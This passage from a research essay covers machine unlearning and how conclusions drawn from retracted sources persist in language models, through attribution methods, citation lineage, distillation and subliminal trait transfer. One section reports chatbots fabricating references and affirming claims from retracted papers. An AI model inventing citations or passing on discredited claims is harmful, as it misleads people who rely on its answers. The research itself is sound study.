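Unlearning does affect statements outside the forget set, but mostly those on similar topics. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far this damage extends. They built their test from the WMDP questions on hazardous biology:

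1. A language model identified the main topic of each question, which gave 584 distinct topics.
2. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning.
3. The language model extracted facts from these articles and wrote multiple-choice questions about them, 352,961 in all.
4. The researchers compared each model's answers before and after unlearning.

The result is a curve instead of a single score:

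ripple effect at distance x = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over topics at distance x

Distance here means how different two articles are according to a numerical representation of their meaning. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B. Accuracy fell most near the unlearned topics, and with nearly all the methods it recovered as distance grew. GradDiff caused large losses even on distant topics, although earlier MMLU tests of the same unlearned models had found little harm. The researchers also tried two of the methods on other models, where accuracy varied with distance in almost the same way.

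Performance dropped much less on questions about the closest topics than on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts, which agrees with Paul and colleagues' findings.

The sizes of the losses call for some caution because the right answer was B or C in 82% of the questions and A in only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues say this doesn't affect the comparison because every model gets the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model prefers. Without using any knowledge, a model would score 44% by always choosing C and 10% by always choosing A.

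For withdrawn data, the larger difficulty is that distance in meaning doesn't measure dependence. The following statements illustrate this.

| Statement | Closeness to "the drug causes no drowsiness" | Rests on trial A? | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | Very close, about the same drug | No | No |
| Sedating drugs slow reactions | Close, about the same side effect | No | No |
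| Drivers may take the drug | Less close, about driving | Yes | Yes |
| A haulage firm need not ask its drivers about the drug | Distant, about employment | Yes | Yes |

A method whose damage fades with distance would do the most harm to the claim about blood pressure, which should survive, and the least to the rule about haulage firms, which has lost its only basis. A smooth curve on RippleBench might be desirable for removing a whole area of knowledge but could be entirely wrong for a retraction.

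Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their search reflects which subjects appear together, not causes or logical relationships. For example, the articles closest to the herbicide Agent Orange include one on a music album of the same name and several about the colour orange. The distances they measure between articles may still be a fair guide to what unlearning damages. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) suggests that the side effects of an edit come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. If so, the effects would spread between facts that the model represents similarly, whether or not one fact supports the other.

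### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study seems to have trained a language model on a source, unlearned that source, and compared the model with one retrained without it on conclusions the source didn't state, though such a study may exist. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It trains a model on 6 million Wikipedia articles and assigns each article 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000, so that a developer can later remove individual articles. It then compares the resulting model with a retrained one.

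The comparison divides facts found in only one article into two groups. A model retrained without that article can't predict the "unique facts", but it can predict the "inferred facts" from general knowledge or a similar article. This is a good test of whether unlearning preserves facts that have other support. However, the facts in both groups appear in the removed article. Testing for dependent conclusions requires statements that appear in no article and that the model stops affirming when it is retrained without the source.

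Treutlein and colleagues' hidden cities could provide such a test at modest cost:

1. Fine-tune a model on distances for many code-named cities. Include separate documents with other facts about each city, such as the name of its mayor, that give no clue to where it is.
2. Choose one city and make its distances the forget set. Apply each unlearning method to a copy of the model.
3. Repeat the fine-tuning without those distances to obtain a retrained model. Use several runs, because the results vary.
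4. Ask all the models about the distances, the city's identity, its common foods and its mayor.

The retrained model should be able to name the mayor but not the food people eat in the city. If an unlearned model can no longer give the distances but still names French dishes, it has kept the conclusion without its source.

Researchers testing this would have to choose invented details that a model can't guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that, on TOFU, even a model that never trained on the forget set gave many answers containing information it supposedly didn't know. This is probably because the retained biographies resemble the missing ones. Without that model for comparison, similar answers from an unlearned model would look like conclusions that had survived.

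The outcome for each statement can be expressed as the share of the source's influence that remains:

remaining influence = (p_unlearned − p_retrained) / (p_original − p_retrained)

Here p is a model's probability of giving the statement. The result is 0 if unlearning matches retraining and 1 if it has no effect. The table shows the result for the drug example, using the invented figures from earlier and two imaginary unlearned models.

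| Statement | Original | Retrained | Unlearned model 1 | Unlearned model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| The drug causes no drowsiness | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Drivers may take the drug | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

In both unlearned models, trial A retains only 4% of its influence on the claim about drowsiness. In Model 1, it retains 80% of its influence on the advice to drivers, so unlearning removed the finding but not the conclusion drawn from it. In Model 2, its influence on that advice also fell to 4%, but the model lost much of its confidence that the drug lowers blood pressure. Unlearning damaged Model 2's knowledge of the drug in general instead of removing only the claims that depended on trial A. Model 2 would get an almost perfect score on a test that left out the blood pressure claim.

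A low probability could also mean that the conclusion is hidden, so the researchers should run a relearning test on both the unlearned and the retrained models, using texts about other cities.

Outside such an artificial setting, nobody has a list of everything a model concluded from a document. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, offer one way to look for conclusions that no one thought to test. Their program gives two models the same prompts, has a third model propose differences between the answers, and checks each proposal statistically on new prompts. When they secretly instructed one model to adopt each of 36 personalities in turn, the program identified the personality every time, even from prompts on other subjects. Running it on an unlearned model and a retrained one could reveal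 surviving conclusions, though a single piece of advice about one drug would be much harder to detect than a change of personality.

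## Can a model's conclusions be traced to the data they rest on?

Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can reveal that a conclusion has survived unlearning, but it requires retraining the model. Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model output, needs only the original model and its training data.

Ordinary training leaves no dependency record, an explicit store of what each conclusion rests on. Attribution is an attempt to reconstruct one afterwards by estimating how much each training document influenced a conclusion. If the estimates for "drivers may take the drug" were accurate, a developer would find trial A near the top of the list of influential documents, and would know that the advice must be removed when the journal retracts the trial's report.

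A document's cross-influence on an answer is how much the answer would change if the model were retrained without that document. It has to be estimated, because measuring it directly for a billion documents would take at least a billion training runs.

### Estimating the effect of a removal

The classic shortcut is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. Let L(z) be the model's loss on training example z, and suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over n examples. The estimate then follows in four steps:

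1. At the lowest point, the gradients of all the training losses add up to zero, so the weights have no reason to move.
2. Removing z takes its share, (1/n)·∇L(z), out of this balance. The weights now have to move to a new lowest point.
3. How far they move depends on the Hessian, H. This is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Balance returns when H × (change in weights) = (1/n)·∇L(z), so the change in weights is about (1/n)·H⁻¹∇L(z).
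4. A small change in the weights alters the loss on a test question by the gradient of that loss, ∇L(test), times the change.

Together, these give:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) describes how changing each weight affects the loss on the removed example, and ∇L(test) does the same for the loss on the question. The raised T means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, enlarges weight changes that barely raise the loss on the other examples and shrinks the rest. If the result is positive, the model does worse on the question without z, so z supported the answer.

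The estimate can be close to the true change, as in this example of a model with one weight. Suppose the weight is the average fall in blood pressure among 100 patients, which is 10 points, and the loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. If one patient's pressure fell by 30 points, the formula predicts that removing that patient will change the average by (10 − 30)/100 = −0.200 points, and the true change is −0.202 points.

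The derivation is difficult to apply to language models for two reasons. First, H is too large to store or invert, so every method has to approximate it. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 billion billion entries, which would fill about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. Second, training stops before the weights reach a lowest point of the loss, which undermines the first step of the derivation.

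Dropping H⁻¹ leaves the same gradient overlap that determines the effect of a small step of gradient ascent. Neither formula has a term for the training history, so a document the model was never trained on would get the same score as an identical one in its training data.

### Searching a whole training corpus

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with billions of weights, using an approximation to the Hessian called EK-FAC. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) reports that work at that scale had covered only a small sample of the training text and fewer than 100 model outputs. TRAK, another method from 2023, compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its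 entries and builds a substitute for the Hessian from those lists.

Chang and colleagues extended the search to an entire corpus of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, for a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TrackStar, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for each passage and divide every component by its typical size, so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate.
2. Compress the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
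3. Reduce the components that many examples share, including those that merely reflect how the test questions are phrased. This step stands in for the inverse Hessian.
4. Scale every list to the same length, then rank the passages by their overlap with the list for the question.

The developer computes each passage's list once and can reuse it for other questions of the same kind. At two bytes per number, the lists would fill about 48 terabytes.

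The researchers tested TrackStar on simple facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ones behind each answer. BM25, an older keyword-matching method, was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that affected the model. The researchers measured this effect by training the finished model on each sentence for a single step. Many influential passages only reinforced general expectations about names, common entities or the kind of relation in question.

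A dependency record has to distinguish these passages from real support. If leaflets for a hundred other drugs contain the sentence "Drivers may take this medicine", they could make the model more likely to repeat it about the new drug, but they are no evidence that the new drug is safe for drivers. A retraction depends on what justified an answer, while an influence score measures only what caused it. Influential passages did state the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text, which is somewhat encouraging.

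A method that works in a small search may not work in a large one. When TRAK had to pick out the right sentences in a set with about 300 distractors, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means a supporting sentence always comes first. Over all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. Chang and colleagues say the main reasons are the type of gradient TRAK uses and that it doesn't scale the gradients to equal length.

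### Checking the estimates against retraining

Training for one more step on a passage shows what adding it would do, not what removing it would have done. The stricter test is the linear datamodeling score:

1. Remove a random selection of training examples, often 1% of them, and retrain the model. Repeat this with many other selections.
2. Record each retrained model's loss on a test question.
3. Predict the same losses by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples.
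4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the predictions put the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

By this measure, the approximations have done badly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) compared TRAK and EK-FAC with a new method that needs no Hessian. The method multiplies each training example's loss by an adjustable weight, which is normally 1. Setting the weight to 0 removes the example. The method then works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how sensitive the final answer is to each weight. It holds the random starting point and the order of the batches fixed, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out.

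For a small image classifier with 1% of its data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method scored about 0.25. For instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, because it estimates the effect of a removal by extrapolating in a straight line from the effect of a tiny change.

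MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures meet this requirement only after modification. One workaround is to train normally for the first few hundred steps, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

The main obstacle is that each test question needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of passes by using each one to measure a weighted mixture of questions. Their program chooses the mixtures so that a few passes give as much information as possible about all the questions. They tested it with 500 questions. The table gives the scores for an image classifier and for a language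 model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories.

| Model and share of data removed | One pass per question | One pass per 5 questions | One pass per 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Language model, 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Image classifier, 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Image classifier, 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

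Near-exact attribution is therefore possible, at least for small models and short stages of fine-tuning. The method lost most of its accuracy when its budget was cut to a tenth, but it still beat every practical alternative as long as it had at least one pass per five questions.

### When either of two documents would do

Even exact influence scores for single documents can mislead. If two documents each suffice for a conclusion, removing either one changes nothing, so both have an influence of zero, yet removing both eliminates the conclusion. If the conclusion needs both documents, as the advice to drivers needs trial A and some general pharmacology, removing either one eliminates it.

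| Change in the conclusion's probability | Either document suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the first document | 0 | −1 |
| Remove only the second document | 0 | −1 |
| Sum of these two effects | 0 | −2 |
| Actual effect of removing both | −1 | −1 |

The left-hand column shows another form of alternative support, since each document can support the conclusion without the other. An influence of zero correctly predicts that the conclusion will remain if either one is removed. But the scores are badly wrong as a list of what the conclusion rests on, because they show no support for a claim that has plenty.

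Influence scores from the original model can mislead developers when retractions come one after another. For example, trials A and B each have little influence on the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, but together they have a large influence. If the journal retracts trial A this year and trial B next year, a developer who relies on the original scores will expect each removal to have a negligible effect and leave the claim in place. Recalculating the scores after the first removal would show that the claim now depends on trial B, but the developer would have to repeat the attribution after every removal.

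This mistake would hardly affect the datamodeling score. If each retrained model lacks a random 1% of the data, only about one model in 10,000 lacks both documents in a given pair. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each setting, so most pairs were never removed together. A score of 0.995 is good evidence about random removals, but real requests usually concern related documents.

Another way to get attribution scores is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula, called a datamodel, to their answers. If each subset contains half the data and either of two documents is enough to produce the conclusion, the datamodel gives each document a score of 0.5. It correctly predicts that removing both documents eliminates the conclusion, but wrongly predicts that removing one halves its probability. No fixed scores can get both cases right, because each score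 would have to be zero while the two added up to one.

Recording the joint effects of every group of documents would be impractical because there are too many groups. A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, and each added document doubles the number of possible groups. Harman rejected updating by degrees of belief because of the same exponential growth. Grouping near-duplicates would help with copies of one report, but not with independent documents that support the same conclusion.

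*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the joint effects of documents without listing each effect. The program repeats the training many times, each time slightly shifting the weights of all the training examples in a random direction. It records how the model's output changes and how the rate of that change varies. Each record mixes the effects of every document and group of documents. By combining many records, the program can estimate how deleting a few chosen documents would change any answer, even to a question nobody anticipated.

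The guarantee holds only if the model's answers are stable, which roughly means that they don't change too sharply when the data changes. Gunn tested this on microgpt, a minimal language model that learns to generate names. The program deleted all 18 names containing "x" and predicted the model's loss on "max". Estimates that included joint effects, using 500 random directions and groups of up to three, were more accurate than a straight-line estimate, as one would expect for such similar names. If each of four documents were fully sufficient for a conclusion on its own, a record limited to groups of three would still predict that removing all four changes nothing.

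### Unlearning with attribution scores

Attribution can also supply what gradient ascent and NPO lack, which is an estimate of how a retrained model would answer. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this lack the missing targets problem. Their method, datamodel matching, has three steps:

1. Fit datamodels by training on many random subsets of the data.
2. For each example in the forget set and a sample of the retain set, subtract the forget set's estimated contributions from the model's current output. The result is a prediction of the retrained model's output.
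3. Fine-tune the model until its outputs match these predictions.

Georgiev and colleagues tested unlearning methods on image classifiers trained on two datasets, one with 10 categories and one with 17. They compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining, while earlier methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Datamodel matching was less accurate for some of the retained images, perhaps because the fine-tuning undid some of the original memorization.

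With the outputs of real retrained models as targets, the fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of a full retraining. This figure excludes the computation for the predictions, which required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. The developer trains those models once and can use the resulting datamodels for many requests. TRAK estimates took about a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results than the datamodels, but better results than the earlier methods.

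They also tried using only each example's influence on itself, ignoring its effects on other examples. This made no difference when the forget set was chosen at random, but it made the predictions clearly worse when the forget set consisted of related images. A withdrawn source is more like a set of related images, so a method that tracks only the source's effect on its own text will miss part of what has to change.

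Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, use a much simpler score on a language model. For each example in the forget set, they calculate the overlap between its gradient and the average gradient of the retain set. A large overlap means that unlearning the example would probably damage retained knowledge, so GUARD unlearns it less strongly:

weight of example i ∝ e^(−overlapᵢ/τ)

The constant τ controls how much the weights differ. The table shows how closely Llama-2 7B's answers matched the correct ones, out of 100, when it had to forget 10% of the TOFU data.

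| Method | Retained authors | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| NPO | 78.5 | 35.2 |
| NPO with GUARD | 89.3 | 33.8 |

With NPO, GUARD preserved more of the retained knowledge without reducing forgetting. These results don't measure how close the model came to a retrained model. On MUSE, which includes that comparison, Niu and colleagues report that privacy leakage was 13.7 points worse than with the best existing method.

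If the developer split the report of trial A into separate examples, GUARD might correctly spare the passages on blood pressure, because trial B's report has similar gradients. But a retained leaflet that took its advice from trial A could protect the passages on drowsiness in the same way, because similar gradients don't distinguish independent evidence from a copy.

### What a frontier model would need

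Attribution could not serve as a dependency record for a frontier model today. If a large training run costs about $26 million, as estimated earlier, tracing a single conclusion with MAGIC would cost between $78 million and $130 million. Retraining without trial A would cost less and correct every conclusion that depended on the trial.

MAGIC also works in the less useful direction, scoring every document for one conclusion, whereas a retraction starts from one document and has to find every conclusion that depends on it. A related technique, forward-mode differentiation, can estimate how removing one document would change all the weights. But it takes at least as much computation as training, so the developer could instead retrain and get an exact result. Gunn's method can start from either a document or a conclusion, but if a large model also needed 500 random directions, preparing the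 records would cost at least $13 billion.

Methods like TrackStar need little enough compute to search a large corpus, but their accuracy at that scale is unknown. Chang and colleagues could not compare their scores with retraining, because repeated pretraining would have taken too much compute. Deleting conclusions based on these scores alone would probably remove some that still had good support and leave others that had none.

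A ranked list of passages could still help a person investigate a particular answer. Searching the corpus for the drug's name and "drivers" would not find the report of trial A if it never mentions driving. An influence search might find it, and a pharmacologist could then judge whether the report was the basis for the advice or only similar in wording. Treutlein and colleagues' hidden cities would be a good test of influence searches, because the fine-tuning is short enough to repeat. When a model names the local food, the search should attribute the answer to the documents about distances, although each of them alone may have almost no influence.

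## What happens when the withdrawn claim has spread to other documents and models?

A withdrawn claim can spread to many other documents and to other models. For example, a leaflet might have taken its advice to drivers from trial A. Even a perfect influence search might then trace the model's advice to that leaflet, and retraining without the trial's report would leave the leaflet in the training data.

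### What belongs to a lineage

Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, define the lineage of a piece of data as the network formed by the data, the computations that use it and everything those computations produce. This includes backups, statistics, trained models and the models' predictions. One of their colleagues lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague kept getting news about the show on his phone, even after he deleted the search record. Cao and Yang wanted systems to remove inferences drawn from deleted data too, and to run afterwards as if the data had never existed.

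"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" (Cao and Yang, 2015) describes a method that works inside a single learning system. The developer rewrites the learning algorithm to use the training data only through a few sums. To forget an example, the developer subtracts its share of each sum and recalculates the model. For a program that detects malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. The method doesn't carry over to language models, because their training can't be reduced to a few sums.

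The lineage of trial A would include reprints, news stories, a systematic review that combines it with trial B, a clinical guideline based on the review, and the leaflet. Cao and Yang hoped that separate systems would cooperate to forget data that had passed between them. They noted that tools for tracking information usually follow only direct copies, because following data through statistical processing too would mark far too much as affected.

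Some of these documents depend only partly on trial A. Suppose blood pressure fell by 16 points in trial A and by 8 in trial B, and the review gives the average, 12. Keeping the review in the retain set trains the model on a figure that is too high, while deleting it discards whatever else the reviewers found. The proper correction is to recalculate the average without trial A, which gives 8. The retraction notice is also part of the lineage, but it should stay because it explains what was wrong with the trial.

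### From retracted trials to clinical guidelines

A large real example comes from medicine, where Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched for research that had used any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, their report on the VITALITY study, identified 847 systematic reviews that had included such trials in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. The team reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses and then repeated them without the retracted trials.

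| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

In about four-fifths of cases, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed, so the remaining trials still supported much the same conclusion. Results were more likely to change in meta-analyses of few studies. The same was true of meta-analyses of harms, where the direction changed in 11.6% of cases, compared with 8.0% for benefits. A claim that a drug has no side effects, like the one from trial A, is therefore more likely than most to lose its support.

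In 5% of the eligible meta-analyses, journals had retracted every study. One of these compared dizziness after droperidol, an anti-nausea drug, with dizziness after a placebo. Without its eight trials, the meta-analysis provides no evidence on whether droperidol affects dizziness. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review containing this meta-analysis describes the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established", although that statement covers many drugs and does not rest on this comparison alone.

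Xu and colleagues traced the most seriously affected results to 68 reviews and 157 guideline documents. The guideline count is rough because it includes at least one guideline whose writers did not use the affected result, and it omits guidelines in other languages and those that cite a retracted trial directly. The team's estimate that one retracted trial affects about three reviews covers only the 312 trials that were included in a meta-analysis.

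Systematic reviews list the trials they include, so forgotten sources cannot explain this spread. Yet 38.3% of the reviews were published after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) cites an estimate that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. A record of the sources behind a conclusion does little good unless someone uses it to find the work that relied on a retracted trial.

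A developer who removed all 1,330 trial reports from a training corpus would still leave these reviews and guidelines in the retain set.

### Do chatbots recognise retracted papers?

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the others corrected or disputed. They asked it to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly positive, and only 1.1% called the claim false.

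A positive answer is not always a mistake, because other research may support the claim. But one of the claims was about a cheetah species known only from a forged fossil, and the journal had retracted the paper describing it in 2012.

In the same study, the researchers accidentally submitted the retraction notice instead of the abstract for two further papers. These papers averaged about 1 on a scale that runs up to 4, while 73% of the others averaged between 3 and 4. The model could evidently use a retraction notice in its prompt, even though it did not supply the same information from its weights.

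Models do learn about some retractions during training. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 prominent articles that had been retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models recognised only 12% to 18% of the retractions, but they wrongly described only 0.1% of articles in good standing as retracted. All three recognised the same 14 retracted articles, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. The reasons they gave for the retractions were usually wrong.

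Chatbots that search the web have also handled retracted articles poorly. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. The five tasks for each article were to write two overviews of its topic, summarize it, identify whether it had been retracted, and give the reason. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five correctly for 8 articles. Three tools designed for research did so for none. Depending on the tool, the overviews included 2 to 8 of the 15 articles without warning that they had been retracted.

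A chatbot that uses few retracted papers may still give unreliable references. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots conclusions from 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of all its answers. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, but it made up references in 82 answers.

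Chatbots also flag valid papers that resemble retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes a test of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues. The reference list included retracted and valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, and papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' work. As with the damage from unlearning, a paper's closeness to the discredited material seems to have mattered more than whether it depended on that material.

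Most of these models are now old, but the problem persists. McIntosh and Agrawal reported in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026) that ChatGPT had recommended a paper on soy labels and taste that a journal had retracted in 2017. They describe only two such cases, so their article doesn't show how often this happens.

None of these tests can identify where a model learned a retracted claim. It may have come from the paper itself, a review or an encyclopedia article.

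### Claims that pass from model to model

Models trained on the withdrawn data can spread its conclusions further. Developers often train new models on synthetic text, which existing models generate. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's answers, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher learned from trial A that drivers may take the drug, the student may learn the same advice without training on the report. A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, could also spread the advice by giving higher scores to answers that contain it.

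Retraining can also fail within one company. If the retain set contains questions and answers that the old model generated, the new model may learn the old model's conclusions from them.

The developer could delete synthetic text that mentions the drug, but hidden signals might remain. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from data that does not mention it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

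1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal. It sometimes names cats far more often than before.

One explanation depends on the two models having the same starting weights. Suppose fine-tuning has given the teacher its trait by changing those weights by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

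step = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The argument does not apply to a student with different starting weights, because Δ has no particular meaning for that student.

Several experiments fit this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. After training on these answers, a student from the same base model improved at counting by 16.8 percentage points. In a modified version, it reached 59.8% accuracy. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

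Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, differed between training and testing. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one.

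But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did observe transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between different models. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the typical size of the increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
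|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are not necessary, but they make a large difference. By analogy, a developer who retrains with some of the old model's output in the retain set would do better to start from new random weights.

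Altering the data is not a dependable remedy. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) states that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones matched only for frequency, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned a preference for dolphins from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. The preference rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

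A trait can also outlast several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on numbers that the previous model generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations still leaned in the teachers' direction on every question. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of the three chains for having teachers that produced plenty of usable data.

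All these experiments concern preferences or a skill, so they don't show that a specific fact, such as a drug's side effect, can pass through unrelated numbers. For trial A, the advice is more likely to spread through synthetic text that openly repeats it.

### Deleting data from a teacher and its students

*Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) extends sharded training to distillation. Its method, PURGE, divides the student into parts and gives each part its own group of teachers, which join the training one after another. When someone withdraws data from a teacher, the developer retrains that teacher, then retrains the one part of the student that learned from it, starting from the point where that teacher joined. With ten equal parts and four teachers for each, this would repeat an average of 6.25% of the student's training. If every part had learned from every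 teacher, the developer would have to retrain the whole student.

The developer must plan for this before training and must control both models. Neither condition holds when another company has trained a student model on a chatbot's answers. Yoon, Jun and No point out that several providers prohibit the use of their models' output to train competitors, but a prohibition does not help a provider find out which student models exist.

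### How far should the retraining standard extend?

The retraining standard can also cover a claim that has spread, by removing more than the forget set S. If L(S) is S plus whatever else the developer decides to withdraw, the reference model becomes Train(D∖L(S)) instead of Train(D∖S). The records the developer needs depend on what L(S) includes.

| What the developer withdraws | Effect in the drug example | Record needed |
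|---|---|---|
| Named examples only | Removes the report of trial A | An identifier for each document |
| Copies and paraphrases too | Also removes reprints and news summaries | The origin of each text, and a search for similar passages |
| Everything derived from them | Also removes the review, guideline, leaflet and synthetic text, and requires retraining the student models | Citations, and logs of which model generated each text and which models trained on it |

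Developers can already keep part of this record. *OriginBlame* (2026) attaches an author's identity to each training record and preserves it as the developer processes the data, so that a withdrawal request yields a precise forget set. The method recovered 96% to 98% of the links between authors and records after the data had changed. Deleting whole datasets would remove 10 to 100 times too much data. But if a journalist describes trial A in new words, the new text has no such link.

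When a trial is retracted, withdrawing only the named report leaves copies and paraphrases in place, even though they add no evidence of their own. Withdrawing everything derived from the trial removes too much, including the review's evidence about trial B, the retraction notice and any article that exposed the fraud. It would still not recreate a world without the trial, since nobody knows what the guideline would have recommended had the trial never been reported.

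A request for secrecy may justify the broader choice, because any derived text could reveal the secret. After a retraction, the developer should withdraw copies, remove derived claims that have no other support, and correct those that relied only partly on trial A. To do this, the developer would need to know what evidence supports each claim in the review, the guideline and the leaflet, as well as which documents came from which.

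## Can a record of support be kept outside the model's weights?

A developer would need a list of what each claim depends on to correct the review, the guideline and the leaflet after trial A's retraction. A trained model's weights contain no such list, but an ordinary program can keep one alongside the model. Jon Doyle wrote an early example in 1978 for his master's thesis at MIT and published it the next year as a truth maintenance system. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) suggests that Doyle's lasting contribution was the idea of giving this job to a separate module, more than any particular mechanism.

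A truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, which makes the inferences and reports each one to the system. The system only works out which of the statements it receives still have support, without interpreting them. A language model could serve as the problem solver.

### Doyle's labels

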